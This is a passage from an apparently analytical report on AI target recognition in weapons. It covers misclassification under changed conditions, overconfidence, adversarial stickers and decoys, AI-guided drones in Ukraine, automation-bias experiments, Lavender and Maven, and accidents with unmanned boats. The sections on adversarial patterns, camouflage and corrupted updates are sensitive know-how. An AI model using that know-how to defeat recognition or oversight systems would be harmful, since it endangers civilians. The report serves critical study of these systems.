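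A user would have trouble noticing this, because the network scored 69% on the types it had seen from that angle. The same mechanism could be dangerous in a weapon. If its training images from directly above show mainly enemy armour, the weapon may label a tractor seen from above as military partly because of the viewpoint.

More training images would not solve every identification problem. Kate Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that most of Ukraine's enormous stock of drone video comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said a model trained on this video can distinguish a tank from a human, but nobody has solved the problem of distinguishing a soldier from a civilian.

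### High confidence in wrong answers

The softmax fraction measures only how a label scores relative to the other labels, though users often read it as the probability that the label is correct. In the example above, the scores 4, 1 and 0 gave "howitzer" 94%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 94%, because the gaps between them are the same. An object that matches every label badly can therefore receive as much confidence as a clear picture of a howitzer.

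Training adds to the problem by pushing the model towards high confidence on familiar images, because the penalty keeps shrinking as the fraction for the correct label approaches 1. It applies no penalty for high confidence on kinds of image missing from the training collection.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 labels given with 90% confidence, about 90 are right. The best-known military example of poor calibration dates from 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking at a slant for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor looking from almost directly overhead for several missiles. Its accuracy was about 25%,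 but its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

In those conditions, an officer who accepted every label given with 90% confidence would have expected one in ten to be wrong, but about three in four would have been. Simpson's account does not show which change caused the loss of accuracy, since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The program was also a prototype from five years ago. Shaya's results make a loss of accuracy plausible for newer networks, but they do not show whether those networks are also overconfident. Shaya calls the wrong labels "confident" but reports only which labels the network chose, not its confidence scores.

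### Simulated images and later updates

Where real images are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. A simulator can show a missile launcher from every angle and in any weather. But simulated images have their own regularities, such as surfaces that are too clean or noise that is too even, and a model can come to depend on them. Moving from simulated to real images is then another distribution shift. Shaya suggests filling gaps in a library with simulated radar images, but warns that they still differ from measured ones.

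The training data can also go out of date. Colijn and Podar give the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a war. Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on recent footage in response to new camouflage and decoys, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

Every update changes a model that has already been tested, and may improve its performance on this month's front line while making it worse elsewhere. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a hypothetical weapon that is trained on images from many climates but tuned and validated only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning could fit it so closely to Europe that it does worse in the tropics, even though its training data included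 them. Updates can also be corrupted. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, imagine a ship that downloads new training data for a weapon over a bad connection. The checks on the file fail to detect the corruption, so the crew loads the update without knowing about it. Because a fleet of drones may share one model, a bad update can reach all of them.

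Developers make these updates deliberately and can test each version before release. A continual-learning system would keep changing in the field. If it trained on its own labels, one mistake could cause others, because a farm truck it had labelled as a military truck would become an example for the next round of training. An enemy could also deliberately show it misleading scenes. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification becomes meaningless for such a weapon, since approval covers only the system as it was on a particular date. The risk is still prospective. Areej cites two attacks from 2026, including a drone attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, but presents neither as a case of a weapon that learned in combat.

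### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

The mismatches described so far were accidental, but an enemy can also create one. Camouflage removes the cues that a recogniser depends on, for instance by breaking up an outline or hiding a warm engine, and a decoy reproduces those cues where there is no weapon. Both can fool people too, but a person can also reason that a tank with no tracks behind it must be fake, whereas an image classifier can use only the patterns it learned in training.

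Adversarial images exploit those patterns more directly. A model's score is the sum of small contributions from thousands of pixels. If someone changes many pixels slightly, each in the direction that favours a wrong label, the score can change a lot while a person sees little difference.

Such patterns can work on real objects. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a road-sign classifier misread it in every laboratory photograph and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the model, which an enemy may not have. A pattern that works on one model may fail on another, or on the same model after an update. Distance, glare, mud and an awkward angle can also stop it from working, and a thermal camera registers heat instead of printed colours. Because the experiment tested a road-sign classifier and not a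 weapon, it doesn't show how often such patterns would succeed in battle.

There is more battlefield evidence of failures caused by ordinary concealment. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a 2026 article in Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because of camouflage. CSIS claims in one place that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but elsewhere that decoys confound recognition algorithms. Both can be true at different times, since a model may recognise an older inflatable tank as a decoy but mistake a newer version for a real tank.

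Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, though it can also lead to unintended engagements if developers respond by letting the recogniser accept weaker evidence of a target. A decoy draws the attack to its own location, which endangers anyone living nearby.

### What AI guidance adds under jamming

Armies keep buying these systems despite their faults because radio control often fails. The most common strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers by live video. According to CSIS, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone that needs its pilot is likely to miss once it enters that zone. Last-mile autonomy lets the pilot lock on to the target from outside the zone. One widely used Ukrainian module, made by The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones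 are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

Learned recognition helps a drone stay locked on its target. Simpler trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose the target when a vehicle drives through shadow. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his software recognises the target as it passes through shadows and treelines. He said that in preliminary results from one brigade, the share of drones that hit their targets rose from 20% to 80%.

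Other published figures are close to Azhnyuk's. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most FPV units hit 30% to 50% of their targets and new pilots as few as 10%, and predicted about 80% with AI (Hunder, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*). CSIS gives a rise from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 80% in Hunder's article was a forecast, Azhnyuk sells the product, and CSIS interviewed him. CSIS puts highly skilled pilots at 30% to 50% without the software, so their hit rate would about double, a much smaller gain than beginners would see.

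Tests give better control over conditions but involve few flights. RBC-Ukraine relays a report in Le Monde that the first ten test launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit. A drone with a true hit rate of 74% would hit ten times in a row about one time in twenty, so the module's true rate could be well below 100%. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a larger government comparison, run in 2026, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. Six companies passed by hitting it at least twice in three attempts. The ministry gives no overall hit rate and mentions neither jamming nor decoys.

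The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. The number of hits would rise with the number of launches even if accuracy stayed the same. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, loitering munitions with a range of over 200 km, in three months, mostly with AI guidance, but Janes does not report what share hit their targets.

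Soldiers' opinions of AI targeting vary. One Ukrainian drone operator told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. In the same article, a former head of a Ukrainian government AI committee said that Russia's fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective. The pilot steers these drones through a trailing cable that jammers cannot affect, and so keeps control all the way to the target without needing a recogniser.

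All these rates measure whether a drone reached the object somebody had selected, not whether that object was the right one. Suppose pilots pick the wrong vehicle in 5 of every 100 launches. At a 20% hit rate, 100 launches hit 19 correct targets and 1 wrong one. At an 80% hit rate, they hit 76 correct targets and 4 wrong ones. The army needs far fewer drones for each target, which is a large military gain, but one hit in twenty is still on the wrong vehicle. Guidance could still reduce accidental harm, because fewer drones would lose their link and crash at random.

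According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, the American targeting system Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In the same figures, Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may do better.

### More data, warnings and abstention

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied data, which is expensive to collect. In *ATRNet-STAR*, each doubling of the number of training images raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, but required twice as many new images as the previous doubling. Spreading a fixed number of images across more angles did not help Shaya's networks. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, while one trained on the same number of images split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%. Shaya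 did not test whether having more images at every angle would change the result.

Pre-training on similar images did not solve the problem either. Shaya tried SARATR-X, a network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. It named vehicles from the background alone 4 to 6 percentage points more often than ConvNeXt did, and it scored 16.8% in the new scenes.

Developers can instead try to detect unfamiliar images. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far a new image lies from the training data, often by comparing patterns inside the network, and raises a warning when the distance exceeds a threshold. The recogniser can then abstain, or give no label. The trade-off from air defence applies here too, because a strict threshold also rejects many good images.

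In an invented example, a drone spots 100 objects, 80 in familiar conditions and 20 in unfamiliar ones. Its recogniser is right 95% of the time on the first group and 25% on the second, so it makes 19 errors. A detector for unfamiliar conditions then sets aside 15 of the unfamiliar objects and, by mistake, 8 of the familiar ones. The remaining 77 objects include about 7 errors, and the five unfamiliar objects the detector missed cause about half of them. A real detector may do worse on the cases that matter, since a good decoy looks familiar.

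Shaya proposes a simpler check for the viewing angle. The angle at which the aircraft took the image is known, so software can compare that angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This check does not require a better network, but it covers only conditions that someone thought to record, and it cannot flag a vehicle that is missing from the library.

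Abstention also depends on having someone to take over. With a human in the loop, the system can send the operator an uncertain label along with the image. A drone that has lost its link can only break off the attack or carry on. If it breaks off whenever the image looks unfamiliar, the army loses some of the strikes under jamming that it bought the software to carry out.

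## Why do operators accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones?

With a human in the loop, a person can reject a recogniser's mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often the person notices them. Researchers have studied this by giving volunteers, cadets and soldiers advice from simulated machines. The evidence from war mostly concerns decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and propose targets for people to approve. These systems are not autonomous weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not cover them. But a person approving their proposals has much the same task as an operator responding to a drone's request.

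### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving an attack on a tractor that the software has labelled a howitzer. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it. For instance, if the software marked a real howitzer but not the family car behind it, an operator who looked only at marked objects would approve the strike.

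The opposite fault is disuse, in which operators ignore a machine that would have helped them. Researchers who study advice from software usually call it algorithm aversion. False alarms are one cause. In the earlier air-defence example, 84% of the alarms were false, so an operator who ignored all of them would usually be right but would let every missile through. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after it had failed.

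An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's accuracy. The accuracy of recognition software changes with terrain and viewing angle, so an operator who learned to rely on it over open fields may need to trust it less over a town.

### How many errors get past the operator

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. An operator who catches 80% of the 50 errors lets 10 through, or 1% of all recommendations. If months of good results make the operator less careful and the catch rate falls to 30%, 35 errors get through, or 3.5%. In general,

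wrong approvals = e × (1 − c)

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that the operator catches.

A more accurate machine can lead to more wrong attacks if the operator catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 5% to 2% of recommendations, but the operator's catch rate falls from 80% to 30%. Wrong approvals then rise from 1% to 1.4% of recommendations. In this example, the better machine reduces wrong approvals only if the operator still catches more than half of its errors.

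Suspicion can also lead operators to reject correct recommendations. If the operator who catches 80% of the errors refuses 10% of the correct recommendations, the army misses 95 of its 950 valid targets. An operator can catch every error by refusing every recommendation, so the catch rate means little without the rate of wrong refusals.

The share of errors operators catch also depends on what they can see. If the screen shows only the information that misled the software, even a careful operator may catch few errors. The Patriot crew's IFF check on the Tornado had the same weakness.

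Adding a second reviewer helps if both check carefully. Two reviewers who each independently catch 80% of errors would miss 2 of the 50. If each assumes the other will check, and both catch only 50%, they would miss about 12, more than the 10 that a single careful reviewer would miss.

### Why people defer

One cause of automation bias is that the machine is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. When the machine is seldom wrong, checking its recommendations seldom reveals a mistake. At an error rate of 5%, an operator has to check 20 recommendations on average to find one mistake, and at 1% the average is 100.

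Workload and time pressure make it harder for operators to check recommendations. A reviewer with 16 cases in an eight-hour shift can spend half an hour on each, but a reviewer with 480 has only one minute for each. Operators then follow the machine as a shortcut instead of looking for other evidence. A display that shows a label and a confidence figure without the evidence behind them may encourage this.

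Operators may also accept a wrong recommendation because they feel less responsible for harm they merely allow. Kahn and colleagues cite findings that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Operators who let a recommendation through may feel they simply didn't interfere, whereas if they block it, they may have to answer for an enemy who escapes. Operators may also be following procedures that require them to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, in which case Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the organisation and not to the operator's bias.

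Deferring can be perfectly sensible, though. Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile,

P(machine right | they disagree) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 0.89

The operator should switch. But if the machine's recommendations are no better than chance, the same calculation gives 0.30, and the operator should keep the original answer. An operator who wrongly believes such a machine is accurate will switch when they should not, even though they reason correctly from that belief.

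### Random advice about simulated strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people responded to advice from a robot that was guessing. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not analyse the pictures at all, and it disagreed with half of the answers regardless of whether they were right.

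| | Students in a laboratory (135) | American adults online (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The loss of accuracy in the last row covers only trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. When the robot agreed, participants kept their answers at least about 98% of the time. Over all trials, the random advice therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

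A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than its projected image. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain device disagreed by text. Their opinion of the robot's ability mattered more. Online participants who thought the robot more capable than themselves were more likely to reverse their answers. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated the robot's ability at this task 3.78 and their own 2.85.

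Participants resisted changing "civilian" to "enemy" more than the reverse, so Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to do harm than to bad advice to refrain from it.

The task made deference likely. Participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second, could not look at it again, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. An operator with live video can often zoom in or ask another unit. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task bears no resemblance to military target identification.

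### Experience with AI and military education

Horowitz and Kahn used a task in which people could check the recommendations for themselves, at least in the easier rounds. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. These recommendations were right half the time.

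Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, however accurate those answers are. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements, which is less often than in Holbrook's experiments but still a large share.

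The main result was that the chance of switching after AI advice varied with people's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured through knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI also switched more often.

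However, half of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. The curve shows who relied on AI more, but only indirectly who relied on it too much. The effect was modest, and the statistical model predicted individual decisions poorly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds, including those where the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice only, the statistical model estimates rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

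Military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, about what they would get by guessing. The difference remained when the model controlled for practice scores. But the surveys were three years apart, and cadets differ from other students in more than their training. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

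They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. They counted advice as followed only when a participant changed their answer, but the cadets' total of 516 rounds seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet, because it is close to the number of easier rounds that should have included any AI advice, about 524. A cadet who was already right and got matching advice from the AI would then count as having rejected correct advice.

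### Soldiers with a replica of a real system

The largest experiment with military participants suggests the opposite of Holbrook's. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a targeting decision-support system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

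In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, but more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for assuming without evidence that officers will approve a machine's proposals without scrutiny.

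The two results conflict less than they seem to. Holbrook's participants weighed a machine's opinion against their own, whereas the Israeli participants judged proposals from a machine or from human colleagues. A soldier could trust colleagues more than software and still accept too many wrong proposals from both. Comparing approval rates does not show how many bad strikes participants would have caught.

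Experiments on civilians at a screen can show that a mechanism exists and which conditions strengthen it, but not how often a trained crew would catch a machine's errors. A crew knows its equipment, works under orders and may have to answer for a death, all of which could encourage checking. But it may also be tired and frightened, or have used a reliable machine for months and built up a trust in it that an experiment of about 12 minutes cannot reproduce. The cadets are more like a military crew, but they had not yet served as officers. The experiments by Holbrook and by Kahn tested only errors of commission, so they don't show how people respond when a machine fails to flag a threat or a civilian.

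### Approval at speed in Gaza and Iran

Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza is well documented, but outsiders cannot verify how carefully people reviewed the output. The NZ Herald reports that one system, Lavender, gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The Israeli military has described it more modestly as a database for cross-referencing intelligence (Sharma 2024, *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*).

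The most serious allegations come from sources who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. In the copy of their report in the AI Incident Database, the sources claimed that the army relied almost completely on Lavender during the first weeks of the war, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers did not have to check thoroughly why Lavender had flagged someone, and that staff treated its output "as if it were a human decision".

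The official procedure is stricter. According to the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, says the military's procedures require several steps to confirm that a target is military and to limit harm to civilians. We cannot tell from written rules what happened on a busy night, or from the sources' testimony how many errors reviewers caught.

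Early reports also claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect, citing a later Washington Post investigation. They attribute the way the military used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, some mistakes would result from policy. An analyst who approves everyone above a score set by commanders is following that policy and may have no automation bias.

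A large increase in proposed names requires either many more reviewers or much shorter reviews. For example, 50 people working eight-hour days would need about 46 days to review 37,000 names at half an hour per name, but only a day and a half at one minute per name. These review times are invented for illustration.

More proposals lead to more wrong approvals even if reviewers stay as careful. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 5% of the proposals in each case were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of the errors, the human-led process would lead to one wrong approval a year and the AI system to one every two days.

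Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to bring targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. The paper adds that 20 people in an Army corps using Maven had earlier matched the targeting work of a 2,000-person team from 2003.

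These accounts support the claims about speed and the formal role of people, but they omit how long officers spent on each target and how many proposals they refused. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the time savings came from faster data handling, which could leave more time for judgment, or from less judgment.

A strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them young girls. Some reports have suggested that AI played a part in selecting the target and that the system used outdated satellite images from when a military facility stood nearby. The Pentagon said it was investigating. The role of AI remains an allegation, and proof that the images were outdated would not confirm it, because old images can mislead a human analyst as easily as a program.

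### What the remedies have achieved in tests

Explanations made the Israeli participants more willing to accept the system's proposals, which helps against disuse. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, they also led to more thoughtful evaluation. It is less certain that explanations help people catch errors. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs make users check the output independently.

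The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, although it was wrong equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were true. A confidence figure on a weapon's display could mislead operators in the same way if the recogniser is overconfident.

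Telling operators that a system is "wrong 1 time in 20" may prompt more checking than telling them it is "95% accurate". *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three experiments in a medical setting, one of which described the same error rate either as accuracy or as a risk of error. Emphasising the risk reduced the AI's influence more, although nobody has shown that the effect lasts through months of military use.

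A forced delay gives the operator time to think before the recommendation appears. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants had to commit to an answer before hearing from the robot, but they still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. Time to think probably helps most when the operator can use it to look at new evidence.

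Training has the most relevant evidence behind it, since the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but no experiment has assigned soldiers to different courses and compared how many errors they catch. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire by making beginners overconfident. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving cars, airliners and air defences, and recommends combining training with better design and procedures.

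Some safeguards do not depend on the operator's state of mind. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* argues that armed forces can, and sometimes must, take precautions outside the human operator's role. For instance, software could block the submission of any target whose latest image is more than a week old, or commanders could cap the number of proposals each reviewer handles in a shift. An army could also insert known errors into practice sessions and count how many its reviewers catch, a figure missing from the public record.

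## Can a person stop a wrong attack once it has begun?

When a human is on the loop, the operator has to catch an error while the weapon is already acting on it. The public evidence on late intervention comes from laboratories, an airliner, a trading firm and unarmed naval test boats. The public evidence on weapons with no link to a person comes mostly from wreckage in Ukraine and from officials and manufacturers with a stake in the war.

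### The time needed to stop an attack

An operator can prevent the harm only if

notice + diagnose + decide + transmit + respond < time until the harm is irreversible

where "respond" is the time the weapon takes to obey. For an unguided shell, the harm becomes irreversible when the gun fires. For a drone, that moment may come a second or two before impact, when the drone can no longer turn away.

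Suppose a drone flies its last 500 metres at 25 metres per second, which takes 20 seconds. The operator needs 6 seconds to notice that the drone's lock has moved from a howitzer to a tractor, 7 to check, 3 to decide and 1 to send the command, and the drone needs 2 to turn away. That adds up to 19 seconds, so the operator stops the attack with one second left, which a glance at another screen would use up. At twice the speed, the drone would hit the tractor after 10 seconds, while the operator was still checking.

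Some new weapons are much faster than this. The Ukrainian company Aero Center is developing an air-defence system called ALITA, whose interceptor drones are meant to fly at up to 450 km/h. At that speed, a drone covers the last 500 metres to its target in 4 seconds. RBC-Ukraine reports that an operator will give the final command to ram or detonate. The operator would have very little time to take that command back.

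A weapon that attacks repeatedly can do more damage during the same delay. If it makes one wrong attack every 10 seconds and the operator's whole reaction takes 40 seconds, it makes four wrong attacks before the stop, at 0, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. In general,

wrong attacks before the stop ≈ attacks per second × reaction time in seconds

If the weapon attacked every 2 seconds, the same reaction time would allow 20 attacks. Slowing it to one attack a minute would limit the damage to a single attack, but an air-defence battery facing a salvo of missiles can't fire that slowly.

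The 40-second estimate holds only if the operator notices the first wrong attack. If the operator has only a 50% chance of noticing each one, it will take two attacks on average for the operator to notice one. If the remaining steps take 30 seconds, two more will follow. If the chance of noticing falls to 20%, the average total rises from four to seven. Keeping the operator alert can therefore matter more than speeding up the radio link.

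Diagnosis can also take far longer than 40 seconds. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers but missed one, which began sending unintended orders to the stock market. The staff knew early on that something was wrong, but they did not know how to stop it. They removed the new software from the servers where it was working, and those servers started sending bad orders too. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

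An operator does not have to find the fault before giving a command that shuts everything down. But shutting down an air-defence battery during a raid exposes the people it protects, so an operator who is unsure what has gone wrong has a reason to wait.

### Why operators notice late

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed echoes during long watches. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and respond whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. An operator supervising a reliable weapon has a similar task, which is harder in one way because an attack on the wrong vehicle may look just like an attack on the right one. Automation bias makes mistakes even harder to catch, because operators who trust the machine look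 less closely.

Operators may also lose situation awareness, meaning their knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is about to happen. Tracking aircraft by hand keeps this knowledge up to date, but someone who has only watched a machine do it must rebuild it after the alarm sounds, perhaps with skills that have faded from lack of use. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

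In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly the airliner by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. They had more than four minutes before it hit the water, but they did not recognise that it had stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. The supervisor of a weapon would rarely have that long, but may only need to press a stop button, which is much easier than flying a stalled airliner.

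When the autopilot disconnected, the flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. Mode confusion occurs when people believe a machine is in one state while it is in another, so their commands have unexpected effects. A similar confusion led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, when the tactical director's order to ready the Patriot launchers released a missile.

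In that case the supervisor was paying attention, and his intervention caused the attack. Designers can reduce this risk by making the stop command work the same way in every mode and by requiring a separate confirmation for any command that allows a weapon to fire.

### Accidents with unarmed drone boats

A mistaken or misdirected command also caused an accident in a US Navy test. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the unmanned boat's engine started. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

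In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that a preliminary investigation pointed to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

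An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this accident and another one weeks later resulted from software failures combined with human error. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Someone may have sent a harmless command that the software misinterpreted, but the Navy has published nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

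A supervisor would probably have had only seconds to cancel the command, whoever or whatever sent it, because the two boats were joined by a towline. Disconnecting the engine's controls before the tow would have been a more dependable precaution. The Navy halted the activity and said it was adding safety procedures, but didn't describe them.

The second accident happened in July, during a test off California meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault on it, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive judged from video of the collision that BlackSea's boat had hit Saronic's and seemed to continue on its course afterwards.

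The stalled boat may have distracted the team from the moving one, but no published account establishes who was supervising the moving boat or whether anyone tried to stop it. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies whose software controlled some of the boats. The pause is weak evidence about which component failed, because the Pentagon did not explain the cause of the accidents and L3Harris defended its product.

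The US Coast Guard found that, in a 2024 collision in Baltimore, the unmanned craft's anti-collision system was off and the crew watching it was inattentive. Suppose such a system misses 5% of dangers and an attentive crew misses 20% of those the system fails to catch. Together they would miss 1%. With the system off, the crew alone would miss 20%, and an inattentive crew would miss more. A crew that wrongly believed the system was on might also watch less closely.

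These boats were unarmed test craft, but the faults concerned engines, communications and supervision, which an armed boat would also have. The BlackSea model involved in July carries a payload of 1,000 pounds, and its intended missions include strikes. An accidental command could start an armed version's engine in the same way. Whether such a command could also fire a weapon would depend on how well the designers had separated the firing circuit from the other controls.

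We can't learn anything about errors in recognising targets from the accidents, because the boats were not selecting any. We also can't work out a failure rate for boats in service, because the Navy has not published how many hours the boats ran without incident, and prototypes fail more often than mature equipment. The test conditions were also easier in some ways than combat. No enemy was jamming the links, and anyone looking could see that a boat was speeding towards another one, whereas a drone diving at the wrong truck may look normal on the operator's screen.

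### Reasons for cutting the link

The main military argument for weapons that need no link to an operator is that the enemy can jam the link. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, writes that AI drones could let Russia and Ukraine bypass jamming and rely less on human operators. A drone without a radio also transmits nothing for the enemy to detect. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that the autonomous version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone, is practically invisible to most Ukrainian detectors because those detectors search for control signals.

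Removing the link to the drone may also protect its pilot. A pilot near the front has to stay within range of the drone, and the enemy can trace radio transmissions to their source and attack it. A crew whose drone needs no further instructions can launch it and leave. According to CSIS, Ukraine wants to use unmanned systems to reduce soldiers' direct involvement in combat, although human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage.

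Developers also expect computer-guided systems to outperform people. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law argues in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that such a system can see a target sooner and be more agile. The BBC adds that Ukrainian developers are cautious about relying on them entirely.

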